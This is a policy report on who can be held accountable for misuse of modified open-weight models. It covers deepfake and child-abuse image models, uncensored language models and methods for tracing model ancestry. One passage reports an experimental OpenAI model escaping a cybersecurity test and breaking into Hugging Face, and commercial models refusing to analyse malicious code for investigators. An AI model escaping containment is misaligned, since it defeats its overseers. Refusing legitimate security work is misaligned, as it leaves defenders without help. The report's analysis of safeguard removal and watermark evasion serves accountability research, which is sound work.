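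ChatBIT was one of several such projects. In *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Cheung (2024) found that researchers at a Chinese aviation company had used Llama 2 in simulations of radar jamming, and that researchers at a sanctioned arms manufacturer had explored it for simulated combat. Cheung calls the licence restrictions "paper tigers".

None of this shows that Llama made the Chinese army more dangerous. Reuters couldn't confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the model's makers didn't say whether anyone had deployed it. They had trained it on only 100,000 military dialogue records, which a Meta executive called "a drop in the ocean".

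The case is more informative about enforcement. It seems to meet three of the four requirements for accountability set out earlier: a duty not to use the model this way, named people bound by that duty, and evidence of a breach in their own paper. The duty is slightly uncertain, because both reports call the model Llama 2 but date it to early 2023, when Meta released the first Llama under a different, research-only licence. The fourth requirement, a remedy, is plainly missing. Meta had no access to cut off, and it could hardly expect a Chinese court to punish the army's researchers on its behalf. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, conclude from the case that access to the weights is a more pressing concern than the licence terms.

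A few days after the Reuters report, Meta was promoting Llama for American national security work, according to Fortune (2024). A developer can waive its own terms for users it approves of, so a ban in a licence lasts only as long as the developer wants it to, even if outsiders rely on it.

No court appears to have ruled on a responsible-use licence for a model. Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but that none had sought damages or an injunction. In the nearest litigation, programmers sued well-known companies that make AI code generators for violating the open-source licences on the programmers' code. National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* reports that the judge let the breach-of-contract claims go ahead but dismissed several others.

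To sue an unknown modifier, a developer would first have to discover the breach. McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for this as "severely lacking" and hope that technical tests of which model another was derived from will eventually help. The developer would then have to find the modifier, show that they had agreed to the terms and prove a loss. Few developers would have a commercial reason to do this over a model they had given away.

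Companies and lawmakers nevertheless treat these terms as a safeguard. When NTIA asked whether open models could undermine people's rights and safety, Meta cited Llama 2's acceptable-use policy. California's AI Transparency Act requires some developers to include certain terms in their licences.

Contractor and colleagues defended licences partly because legislation is slow and developers can write a licence today. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses to forbid, because companies can also use private terms to discourage research and competition. Legislation has another advantage when users can't be identified, because it applies whether or not they ever saw a licence.

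## What misuse of modified open models is documented, and who was held to account?

Stalking someone or making child abuse images is a crime regardless of the developer's licence. American prosecutors have charged people who used image models for both, and San Francisco has shut down several "nudify" sites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. One lawsuit also names Stability AI, an original developer, as a defendant. In the cases below, no one sued a host, or a modifier who only published altered weights for others to use.

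### Models made to depict real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted published models that generate deepfakes, meaning images of identifiable people. It started with Civitai, a host popular with users of image models, where uploaders can tag a model "Celebrity". By December 2024, 34,439 models had this tag and had been downloaded 14.9 million times. Four in five were adapters. Some depicted people who were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

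The researchers then took 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face, all derived from two open-weight families, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux. They read each model's name and description and classified 2,081 as deepfake models. About 96% of these depicted women, and all but 197 were on Civitai.

The original model was easy to identify because the researchers had searched for derivatives whose names included the model family's name. The people who made the derivatives are harder to identify. On Civitai, 2,804 accounts had uploaded the "Celebrity" models. One account uploaded 975 of them, while about half the accounts uploaded only one. Hawkins and colleagues didn't try to find out who owned the accounts, and they report no legal action against any of the owners.

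Hawkins and colleagues also didn't generate any images with the models, for ethical reasons, so their figures measure how available these models are rather than how many people they have harmed. The figures also don't show how many of the models produce sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". They suspect that many uploaders disguise a sexual purpose, because Civitai forbids sexual pictures of real people on its pages. This seems likely, given that 14 of the 100 most downloaded models depicted performers in pornography, but the true share is unknown.

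### Child sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity with legal permission to view child sexual abuse imagery in order to have it removed. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that analysts found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. Part of the increase may come from how the charity works, because its totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, according to its web page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The page also notes that many more open video models became available in 2025.

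The foundation calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders, but it doesn't break down the 8,029 items by model. Its analysts can read what offenders write on forums, and image files sometimes contain a record of the model and software that produced them, though offenders can delete it. Casper and colleagues also describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for this crime, but they cite an earlier report from the foundation, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. They also cite Hawkins and colleagues, who found that neither host had models designed to produce photorealistic images of minors.

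People trade such models on the dark web, the part of the internet reached through anonymising software. In December 2025 the foundation's analysts found 202 models on one forum there, some of them made to depict identified victims of past abuse.

On some of these forums, members advise each other not to use models that run on a company's servers, such as xAI's Grok, because they worry that the company keeps records that could identify them. Moderators ban people who try to use them. This is strong evidence that some offenders choose open models partly because nobody can trace their requests, but it comes only from the forums that analysts can see, and other offenders are much less careful.

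The makers of these models may escape prosecution even if police find them. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, no US federal law explicitly criminalizes creating or sharing a model designed to produce abuse imagery, as opposed to the imagery itself. When the foundation published its report in March 2026, Britain's Parliament was close to passing a bill that would explicitly criminalize creating or sharing such models.

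### Two prosecutions of users

In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man in 2024 with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors* alleges that he sent some of the images to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram. It says Instagram reported his account to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passed the tip on, and investigators then found his prompts on his devices. The Independent reports that they also found more than 13,000 AI-generated images.

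Prosecutors could name the model because they had the defendant's computer, which they obtained because he had allegedly used Instagram. If he had kept everything on his own computer, Stability AI couldn't have alerted anyone, since it had no record of what he was doing.

The charges were producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and sending obscene material to a child under 16. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026). *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*, by the child-protection group PACT, explains that the judges considered themselves bound by two Supreme Court decisions. A 1969 decision lets people possess obscene material in their own homes, and a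 2002 decision protects sexual imagery that doesn't depict an actual child. The judge who wrote the opinion also asked the Supreme Court to revisit the issue, because modern AI images are almost impossible to tell from photographs.

The ruling covers only possession at home of images that don't depict a particular child, so the other three charges could go ahead. But it makes cases even less likely when someone generates images and never shares them.

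James Strahler, an Ohio man, was sentenced to 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, reports that he harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images between December 2024 and June 2025. He also made sexual images of boys from his community and posted them online. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to charges that included publishing digital forgeries. Prosecutors believe he is the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against posting intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent.

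Strahler had installed more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. The prosecutors' statement doesn't name them, so readers can't tell whether any were open-weight. Prosecutors had little need to identify the models, because Strahler had telephoned and texted his victims, and their complaints to local police led to the FBI's involvement. Identifying the model matters much more when someone wants to hold its developer responsible.

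### Lawsuits against apps and a developer

Many people who misuse image models never handle the weights. They use a website or app whose operator runs the model for them. These operators are deployers, and they are easier to find than home users.

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of a group of nudify sites. His office says the sites run on open-source models adapted to produce pornography. According to a passage of the complaint quoted by KQED, older releases and pornographic fine-tunes "continue to circulate online" even when developers add safeguards to a new release, a problem that a recall would also face.

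The lawsuit had some success. MLex's *Websites that make deepfake porn shut down, San Francisco city attorney announces* (2025) reports that one operator, Briver, accepted a permanent ban on running such sites and paid a $100,000 penalty. *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, from the San Francisco City Attorney's Office, reports that ten sites were by then offline or inaccessible in California.

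Chiu later said in Indicator's *San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* that eleven sites had shut down, "at least in California". The city had formally notified eight defendants of the suit, and two had settled. It expected default judgments against at least three others and was still trying to reach one more. Courts can issue a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond. The judgment establishes who is responsible, but collecting money from a company that ignored the lawsuit could be difficult, especially if it is abroad.

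The family of a New Jersey teenager is also suing the overseas company behind the app ClothOff. New Jersey 101.5 reports that classmates used the app to make fake nude pictures of her and other girls. It isn't clear what model the app uses, so the case may not involve open weights.

A class action in California targets AI developers. Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in March 2026 over sexual images that someone had made from photographs of them. In July, their lawyers added two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) quotes the allegation that, for the Tennessee images, the app on the perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". If that is true, Stability AI supplied a model, somebody else built an app with it, and a third person made the images.

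The plaintiffs base much of their case on what Stability AI did before release. According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, they allege the company released the first version of Stable Diffusion despite knowing that its training data contained child abuse imagery. They also say it strengthened the safeguards in version 2, then weakened them when users complained. Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, accuses the company of "choosing profits over safety".

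Stability AI told the reporters that it had "implemented robust safeguards" and that any suggestion that safety wasn't a top priority was "categorically wrong". Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, MIT and elsewhere found that version 2 was much less popular than the versions before and after it, and that a later version produced a higher proportion of sexual content. These findings support the plaintiffs' account of what changed but don't show why the company changed it. No court appears to have ruled on the claims against Stability AI.

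The claims against xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, are a useful comparison because Grok is a closed model. One plaintiff says her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images from a single childhood photograph. The company reported him to NCMEC, but the plaintiffs say it left out the generated images and his IP address. They also say it ignored repeated requests from investigators, which delayed the case by weeks. Police eventually charged the man, who died two days later.

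If these allegations are true, xAI had all the information that Stability AI lacked but did little to help investigators find him. A developer that runs its own model can make a user accountable only if it keeps good records and hands them over.

| Case | Model involved | How the model became known | Defendant | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Anderegg* | Stable Diffusion (open) | Evidence on his devices | User | Possession charge dismissed; three charges remain |
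| James Strahler | More than 100, unnamed | Not stated publicly | User | 15 years in prison |
| San Francisco nudify sites | Open models, according to the city | City's investigation | App operators | Two settlements, one with a $100,000 penalty; 11 sites closed, at least in California |
| ClothOff | Not identified | – | App operator | Suit filed |
| Class action, Tennessee images | Stability AI's image tools, as alleged | Plaintiffs' claim about the app | Original developer | No known ruling |
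| Class action, stepfather's images | Grok (closed) | Company's own report to NCMEC | Original developer, also the deployer | Suit pending; user charged but died |

### Language models without safeguards

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), from the security company 10a Labs, looked for open language models that people had altered to stop them from refusing requests, and then for software that uses those models.

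They searched Hugging Face for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese and went through the pages of 15 known producers. This gave them 17,727 candidates published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They then had a language model, GPT-5, sort the candidates into categories. It rejected 30% as irrelevant and classed the rest as follows:

- 3,471 originals, meaning models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed
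- 8,164 compressed copies of such models
- 547 merges
- 178 datasets for making models behave maliciously

Nobody checked a sample of these labels by hand, so the error rate is unknown, as 10a Labs acknowledges. It cites two other studies, one by Sokhansanj that counted 8,608 models and one by Lin and colleagues that counted 11,000. Both figures fall between 10a Labs' count of originals and its overall total of 12,360, but the three studies used different methods, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Sokhansanj also tested such models and found that they complied with 74% of unsafe requests, so a model advertised as having no safeguards may still refuse some.

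Producers published about 89 originals a month until late 2025, when someone released a tool that automates the work. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month.

### Why deleting one copy does little

There are 2.4 compressed copies for every original. If Hugging Face deletes an original, those copies stay online under other accounts and often in other formats. Some are also in the online library of Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, and Hugging Face does not control that library. Software developers may not notice that the original was deleted. About 43% of the applications in the study mention Ollama in their documentation, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

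The number of copies per model varies widely around the average. One producer's 192 originals have about 1,800 of the copies, an average of more than nine each. The remaining originals average fewer than two, and some may have none. Deleting an obscure model could therefore remove it from public view, at least until someone with a private copy uploads it again. Popular models, which are presumably the ones most people use, are much harder to remove.

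Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so a host could reach many more copies through these accounts than by pursuing the at least 1,055 producers. One of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. It had published 936 copies, and 10a Labs says other copies of these models remain in circulation.

### How many of the applications are malicious?

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a model without safeguards. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. These were meant for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards.

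That last category is broad and could include things that are distasteful but legal. The study put the other 1,232 applications in a category called "ambiguous" and counted none of them as harmless, even though 16% of all the applications process documents. A quarter is therefore a rough estimate of how many applications declare a bad purpose, not of how often people use these models to do harm.

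Only nine of the applications were dedicated malware generators. Another 257 were cybersecurity tools, which can be for defenders as well as attackers. Most of the applications seem to have few users. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, and the applications averaged roughly seven stars each, or about 11,600 in total.

One GitHub user published two of the more blatant examples, a hacking assistant and a malware generator. Both run on a derivative of Mistral AI's Mixtral. The researchers could identify the model because the applications named it, but they deliberately didn't try to find out who was behind any account. The study documents many such tools, but it doesn't link any of them to an attack or a victim, and it identifies no defendant.

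10a Labs cites a study of underground marketplaces by Lin and colleagues, who found malicious actors there removing safeguards from open-weight models. Casper and colleagues point to research on variants fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

### Which cases come to light

Everyone in the criminal cases above left traces outside the model. One allegedly used Instagram, one telephoned his victims, and one used a chatbot whose owner had a legal duty to report him. Someone who runs a model at home, shares the results only through encrypted messages and never contacts the victim is much less likely to appear in court records. The Internet Watch Foundation says this is why it cannot see a substantial part of the abuse material.

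Counting cases is a poor way to compare misuse of open and closed models. American internet companies must report suspected child sexual exploitation, so misuse of a hosted model can produce a report even if no victim complains. Nobody sends such a report about a model on a private computer, so these reports make open models look safer than they are. Researchers' counts have the opposite bias, because anyone can search Hugging Face for models with suspicious names, but outsiders can't search the requests people send to Grok.

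Many of the models in these counts also have lawful uses. Of the 619 Stable Diffusion and Flux derivatives that Hawkins and colleagues found advertised for sexual content, 362 didn't target an identifiable person. Most of these probably serve people who want legal pornography. Some of the harm would have happened anyway, since people made fake nudes with Photoshop before they had AI models. Release decisions should depend on marginal risk, the harm that open weights add to what existing tools make possible, and none of these case counts measures that.

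Refusals can also get in the way of legitimate work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

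## Can a model found in use be traced to the model it was made from?

An investigator who has the weights of two models can usually tell whether one was made from the other. Comparing the models' answers sometimes works too. Neither method identifies the person who ran the model.

Suppose a bank's customers receive fraudulent messages that seem to come from a language model. An investigator would want to know which model produced the messages, which published model it was made from, and who ran it. Statistical tests can help answer the first two questions, but finding out who ran the model takes ordinary detective work on accounts, payments, servers and seized devices.

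An unaltered copy of a published model is easy to trace. Anyone can compute its checksum, a short code that depends on every number in the file, and compare it with the checksum of the original. But changing a single weight changes the checksum, so tracing a modified model requires other methods.

### Comparing the weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units, which have no natural order. The random numbers that training starts from determine which unit ends up in which position. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place, so unit 500 of a fine-tuned model should still resemble unit 500 of its parent. In an unrelated model, the closest match to that unit could be anywhere in the layer.

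Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a test, which they apply to one layer at a time:

1. Measure how similar each unit in one model is to each unit in the other.
2. Pair up the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether the paired units are in the same positions, using Spearman's rank correlation: *r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)). Here *h* is the number of units, and *d* is the difference in position between the two units in a pair.
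4. Convert *r* into a p-value and combine the p-values from all the layers.

*r* is 1 if every unit pairs with the one in the same position, and close to 0 if the pairing is random. The p-value is the probability of a match at least this good between two models with separate random starts.

Researchers tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture, or internal layout, as Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and all 69 had p-values too small for the software to represent, below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. When they compared Llama 2 with four unrelated models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88, as chance would produce.

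Even heavy fine-tuning didn't hide a model's origin. The test identified Llemma as a related model despite its further training on 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the number Meta used to train Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu, the leaked Mistral AI model, to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

This version works only on models with the same architecture, and a modifier can hide a model's origin from it by rearranging the model's weights without changing its behaviour. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version that looks within each layer for relationships that should survive this rearrangement. It gave values near zero for related models, even after the researchers had retrained one of a model's layers from scratch. It also works across architectures, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The second version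 has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs looked like chance. Only experiments support its resistance to deliberate evasion, because nobody can list every possible disguise.

A positive result shows only that two models share some ancestry. If two companies each fine-tune Llama 2, the test will link their models even though neither company copied the other.

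### Comparing the answers

The operator of a scam site won't hand over the model's weights, but anyone who can use the site can send the model prompts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) introduces a test that needs no other access to the suspect model.

The tester sends the same random, unfinished pieces of text to the suspect model and its possible parent, and records only the first token of each reply. The similarity of the two models is the share of prompts on which these tokens match:

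μ = matching first tokens / number of prompts

Some matches will happen by chance, so the tester also compares the suspect model with a set of control models that are not its ancestors. The tester then uses a z-test, a standard way to compare two proportions, to check whether the possible parent matches the suspect model significantly more often than each control does. The possible parent must pass this test against every control, and the tester sets a stricter significance threshold because there are several comparisons.

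Suppose the suspect model agrees with its possible parent on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 35%. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. If the figures were 36% and 35%, the tester couldn't conclude anything.

Nikolić and colleagues tested whether models could be traced to their parents, using more than 600 models from Hugging Face and naming no suspected parent in advance. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80% to 90% of the true parent-child links, and 90% to 95% of the links it reported were correct. When they named one possible parent in advance, nearly all the reported links were correct.

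With more prompts, the test found more true links but also more false ones. A larger sample picks up fainter similarities, and some of these exist between unrelated models, perhaps because their developers used similar training data. The 5% limit on statistical false alarms doesn't cover this kind of error. Using a different measure of output similarity, Zhu and colleagues found that two independently trained models behaved more like Llama 2 than CodeLlama did, even though Meta made CodeLlama from Llama 2.

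The choice of controls therefore matters a great deal. With four randomly chosen controls, only 55% of the reported links were correct in one collection of models and fewer than 10% in the other, which included specialised medical and coding models. A medical model will look unusually similar to another medical model if all the controls are general chatbots.

Extensive fine-tuning also weakens the signal, because it changes the answers that the test compares. More seriously for misuse cases, Nikolić and colleagues mainly evaluated the test assuming that the modifier isn't trying to evade it. That assumption is reasonable when a company has lost track of its own models, but much less so when the modifier is a fraudster.

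### Using the order of the training data

Language models retain text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle training data into a random order, so a model with no connection to a particular training run shouldn't show any trace of that run's order, even if its developer used exactly the same texts.

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this effect to test whether one model was made from another. The original developer takes a sample of its training passages and measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one. It then calculates the Spearman correlation between these probabilities and the passages' positions in the training order. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the developer can improve the test by subtracting the score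 that an unrelated model gives the same passage.

The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but it is statistically clear with enough passages. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested just over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training data, and found a p-value of 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. The three models with the weakest results had become much worse at predicting text, so fine-tuning had hidden the link only by damaging them.

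The test also turned up a mistake in a model's official documentation. Researchers often use a version of Pythia that its developer describes as trained on data without duplicates, but the test strongly suggested that it was trained on data with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Provenance tests can therefore reveal honest errors in documentation as well as deliberate concealment.

Few outsiders could run this test on most open-weight models, because it requires the training data in its original order. Developers often keep that data secret for commercial reasons or for fear of copyright lawsuits. A developer could run the test privately, but a court would have to trust the developer. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others can check the result.

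They also tried to answer the investigator's first question, which model produced a given text. One approach looks for phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data. It needed several hundred thousand tokens of text even when the model was unmodified, so it can't be used on social media posts or a few scam messages.

The other approach needs much less text but much more computation. The developer repeats the last part of training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under these retrained versions. With 640 tokens (roughly 500 words) from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave p-values above 0.06. In experiments with much smaller models, the test stopped working after the model was fine-tuned on as little as 1% of the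 amount of data used in the original training.

Even a clear result would point to a family of models, because the test looks for traces of the original training run, and every derivative can inherit those.

### Reconstructing a family tree

Investigators often need to know which of two related models came first. If a model has a dangerous flaw, its descendants may have inherited it, but its parent may not have it. Most tests that compare two models can't show which was made from the other.

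Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, combined two measurements of the weights. The first is the distance between two models, averaged over their layers, which is usually smallest between a parent and its child. The second is kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. For weights *w* with mean *m*, it is

kurtosis = average of (*w* − *m*)⁴ / (average of (*w* − *m*)²)²

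Researchers found that a model's kurtosis tends to rise while it learns general skills and fall during fine-tuning for a narrow task. If models A and C are both close to B but far from each other, B must be between them in the tree. If A has the highest kurtosis and the other two are fine-tunes, A is probably the grandparent, B the parent and C the child. If B has the highest, A and C are probably both its children. For larger families, an algorithm looks for the tree that best fits all the distances and directions.

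Horwitz and colleagues tested whether models could be traced to the ones they were made from, using more than 500 models, mainly image-recognition models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. They recovered 85% to 100% of the links in each tree of ordinary fine-tunes, counting a link as correct only if it showed which model came from the other. For trees that mixed ordinary fine-tunes with adapters, they recovered 90%. They also reconstructed the relationships between five versions of Stable Diffusion with one mistake. Compressing half of the models reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

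These conditions were fairly favourable because the researchers gave the algorithm the number of families and specified whether each model had gone through general training or specialised fine-tuning. An investigator might not have either piece of information.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, tried to work out which model was fine-tuned from which without using the weights. They used only the probabilities that each model gave to sample texts. Some commercial services report these probabilities. Fine-tuning a model to summarise articles makes the summaries in the training data more probable, and models later fine-tuned from it partly inherit the change. A model should therefore differ from its true parent only on the one task its own maker added.

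For each possible parent, they calculated how much more probable the child found the examples for each task. They then scored the candidate as follows:

score = largest increase − the larger of (second-largest increase, largest decrease)

A grandparent scores lower because the child has improved on two tasks since the grandparent. A sibling usually scores lower because it is better than the child at the sibling's own task.

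Ogawa and colleagues tested this method on 25 trees of seven or nine models. It picked the right parent 74% of the time when they had the original fine-tuning examples, and 56% when they had only similar ones. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven. With similar examples and a larger starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell to 23%. The method also assumes that the investigator knows the original model, has every model in the tree, and knows which tasks the modifiers might have used. A company checking a contractor's work might have all this, but police who found a scam site would probably have very little of it.

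### Marks that the developer adds

Developers can also mark a model before publishing it. A fingerprint is an unusual behaviour the developer trains into the model, such as giving a particular reply to a secret prompt. A watermark can be a faint pattern in the weights or a statistical pattern in the text the model generates.

Many text watermarks depend on the software that picks each word, and Casper and colleagues point out that users of an open-weight model can switch that software off. A watermark in the weights, also meant to identify a model's output, is harder to avoid. But Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Gloaguen and colleagues in which these watermarks could become undetectable after common changes such as fine-tuning, compression, merging and pruning (removing the less important weights). People who modify models make all of these changes for ordinary reasons, so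 they can erase a watermark without knowing it was there.

Some marks survive changes to a model much better than others, but no standard benchmark tests them against realistic combinations of changes, such as compression followed by fine-tuning. For now, finding a distinctive mark is good evidence that one model was made from another, but failing to find one is weak evidence that it wasn't. If a fingerprint depends on a secret prompt, the developer may have to reveal the prompt to convince a court, and then anyone can train a model not to respond to it.

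A mark also can't show who downloaded the model if everyone receives the same file. A developer could give each approved recipient a differently marked copy, but this would no longer be an ordinary open release. If a recipient shared their copy, the mark would lead only to that first recipient.

Developers seem to make little use of these methods. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025 and found no mention of provenance techniques. Some developers may use them without saying so, particularly if their marks depend on secrecy.

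Another approach is proof of training, in which a developer creates a cryptographic record that others can check. The record could prove that the developer trained the model in a particular way, such as without certain harmful data, and the developer might not have to publish the rest of the data. According to Casper and colleagues, these proofs still require far too much computation for large models. They also work only if whoever trains the model cooperates. Honest developers who modify a model could use them to document their work, but someone making a model for fraud would have no reason to.

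### Merged and distilled models

Most of these methods assume that a model has one parent. A merged model's weights may be an average of several parents' weights, which can weaken each parent's signal. Horwitz and colleagues had some success identifying both parents of a merged model, but only in a preliminary experiment. Ogawa and colleagues excluded merges.

In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present a method that can trace a model to several ancestors. It compares the model's answers with those of a pool of candidates. If the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, the method adds it to a list of likely ancestors, removes it from the pool and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate passes the test. They tested the method on 455 models from Hugging Face. When a pool of 50 contained two true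 ancestors, the list included both 96% of the time and had 2.1 names on average.

However, those test cases came from chains in which each model was made from the one before it, so two ancestors meant a parent and a grandparent. The results don't show that the method would work equally well for a merge of two unrelated models. None of the methods here can reliably measure how much each parent contributed to a merged model, which a court might want to know before dividing responsibility between the parents' developers.

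Tracing is harder still after distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. The new model can learn a great deal from the old one without containing any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues deliberately treat such a model as independent, because its training starts from its own random weights. Comparing the two models' answers might reveal a resemblance, but it would be hard to tell whether this came from distillation or from training on similar data. Casper and colleagues list distillation among the unsolved problems, though they think the training-order test might eventually help.

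### Searching millions of models

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false matches when someone uses it to search a large site. Suppose a developer searches 2 million models for descendants of its own model, and 1,000 of them are descendants. If the test detects 95% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the other models, it will flag 950 descendants and 19,990 models that are not descendants.

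The test will correctly flag 950 models descended from the developer's model. It will also flag 1% of the 1,999,000 unrelated models, or about 20,000. Fewer than 5% of the flags will be correct, because unrelated models outnumber descendants by about 2,000 to one.

Results from small benchmarks can be misleading. In one of the collections that Nikolić and colleagues used, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives. Even if 90% of the links a test reports in that collection are correct, the share could be much lower on a site where few models descend from the one in question. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar effect with only 50 candidates. Older methods that checked each possible parent separately became increasingly likely to report a link to an unrelated model as the pool grew.

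Testing a single suspect is very different if there is already a good reason to suspect it. In this example, a true descendant is 95 times as likely to be flagged as an unrelated model, so a positive result multiplies the odds of descent by 95:

| Chance of descent before the test | Chance after a positive result |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

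The first row is like picking a model at random from the site. The last row might describe a model whose maker worked with the original, gave the new model the same unusual features and has refused to explain where it came from.

A developer could run a second test on the flagged models. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 900 true descendants and 200 unrelated models would remain. But if both tests compare answers, the same resemblances are likely to cause errors in both, so the improvement could be much smaller.

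Comparing weights works better for searching public models because the false-alarm rate can be far lower. With a p-value threshold of one in a billion, the first version of Zhu and colleagues' test should give almost no false alarms among 2 million models, provided its assumptions hold. It would still have detected all 69 related pairs in their experiment.

One such comparison takes little compute, but mapping an entire site takes far more because 2 million models form about 2 trillion possible pairs. Differences in architecture would rule out many of these pairs for the simpler tests, but Casper and colleagues still consider it infeasible to monitor the whole ecosystem continuously with current methods. A host could more easily check new uploads against a short list of well-known originals, but would still miss models that people keep on private servers.

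### What a court would need

A court would need to be sure that the experts had tested the right model. An operator can replace the model behind a website in minutes, so investigators should save the weights if they can get them. Otherwise they need a dated record of their prompts and the replies.

The experts would also have to explain why they tested that model. If the plaintiff had sued the maker of the closest match among 2 million models, a p-value of 0.01 would be very weak evidence. The experts would need error rates for the kind of modification at issue, because a test that works on lightly fine-tuned models may not work on a heavily altered merge. Someone other than the developer should also be able to repeat the test. The weight comparison meets this requirement when both models are public, because the other side's experts can run it themselves.

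A defendant could use the same methods. Qiu and colleagues propose treating a high p-value as evidence that a model isn't derived from any of the candidates. In their experiments, the p-value averaged more than 0.85 for unrelated models and close to zero for derived ones. But a high p-value means only that the test didn't find a link. The model could still descend from one that wasn't among the candidates, or its maker could have hidden the connection.

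Even conclusive proof that a scam chatbot contains Meta's weights wouldn't show who ran the chatbot, or whether the harmful behaviour came from Meta or from someone who modified the model later. Linking a fraudulent message to gpt-oss-120b would still leave millions of downloads to consider, plus the copies people have shared privately. Tse and colleagues add that people can remove or bypass labels built into a model's weights, which makes it harder to trace content to its source.

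To find the person, investigators would have to trace the money from the fraud or ask a hosting company who paid for the server. If they seize a computer, they may find the model file, along with saved prompts and records of when someone used it. A provenance test could then show which published model the file came from, but the evidence against the owner would be the computer and its contents. A search of the defendant's devices provided this kind of evidence in *Anderegg*.

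## Which companies along the way can still be identified and regulated?

Several businesses between the original developer and the user can still be identified, including the company that rents out a scam site's server. A regulator can impose duties on these businesses even if it never finds the person who modified the model. Each one sees a different part of what happens.

| Business | What it can see | What it can stop | What escapes it |
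|---|---|---|---|
| Model host | Uploaded files and the accounts behind them | Downloads from its own site | Existing copies and other hosts |
| Inference provider | Customers, prompts and answers | Single requests or whole accounts | People who run the model themselves |
| Cloud provider | Who rented which hardware, and for how long | The rental | Most of what customers do on the server |
| Chip maker | The first buyer | The sale | Resale, smuggling and chips already sold |
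| Code repository | Code, instructions and links | Projects openly built for abuse | Projects with a vague purpose |
| App store | Apps and their developers | Distribution through the store | Websites |
| Payment firm | Merchants and their income | A site's income | Anything people give away |

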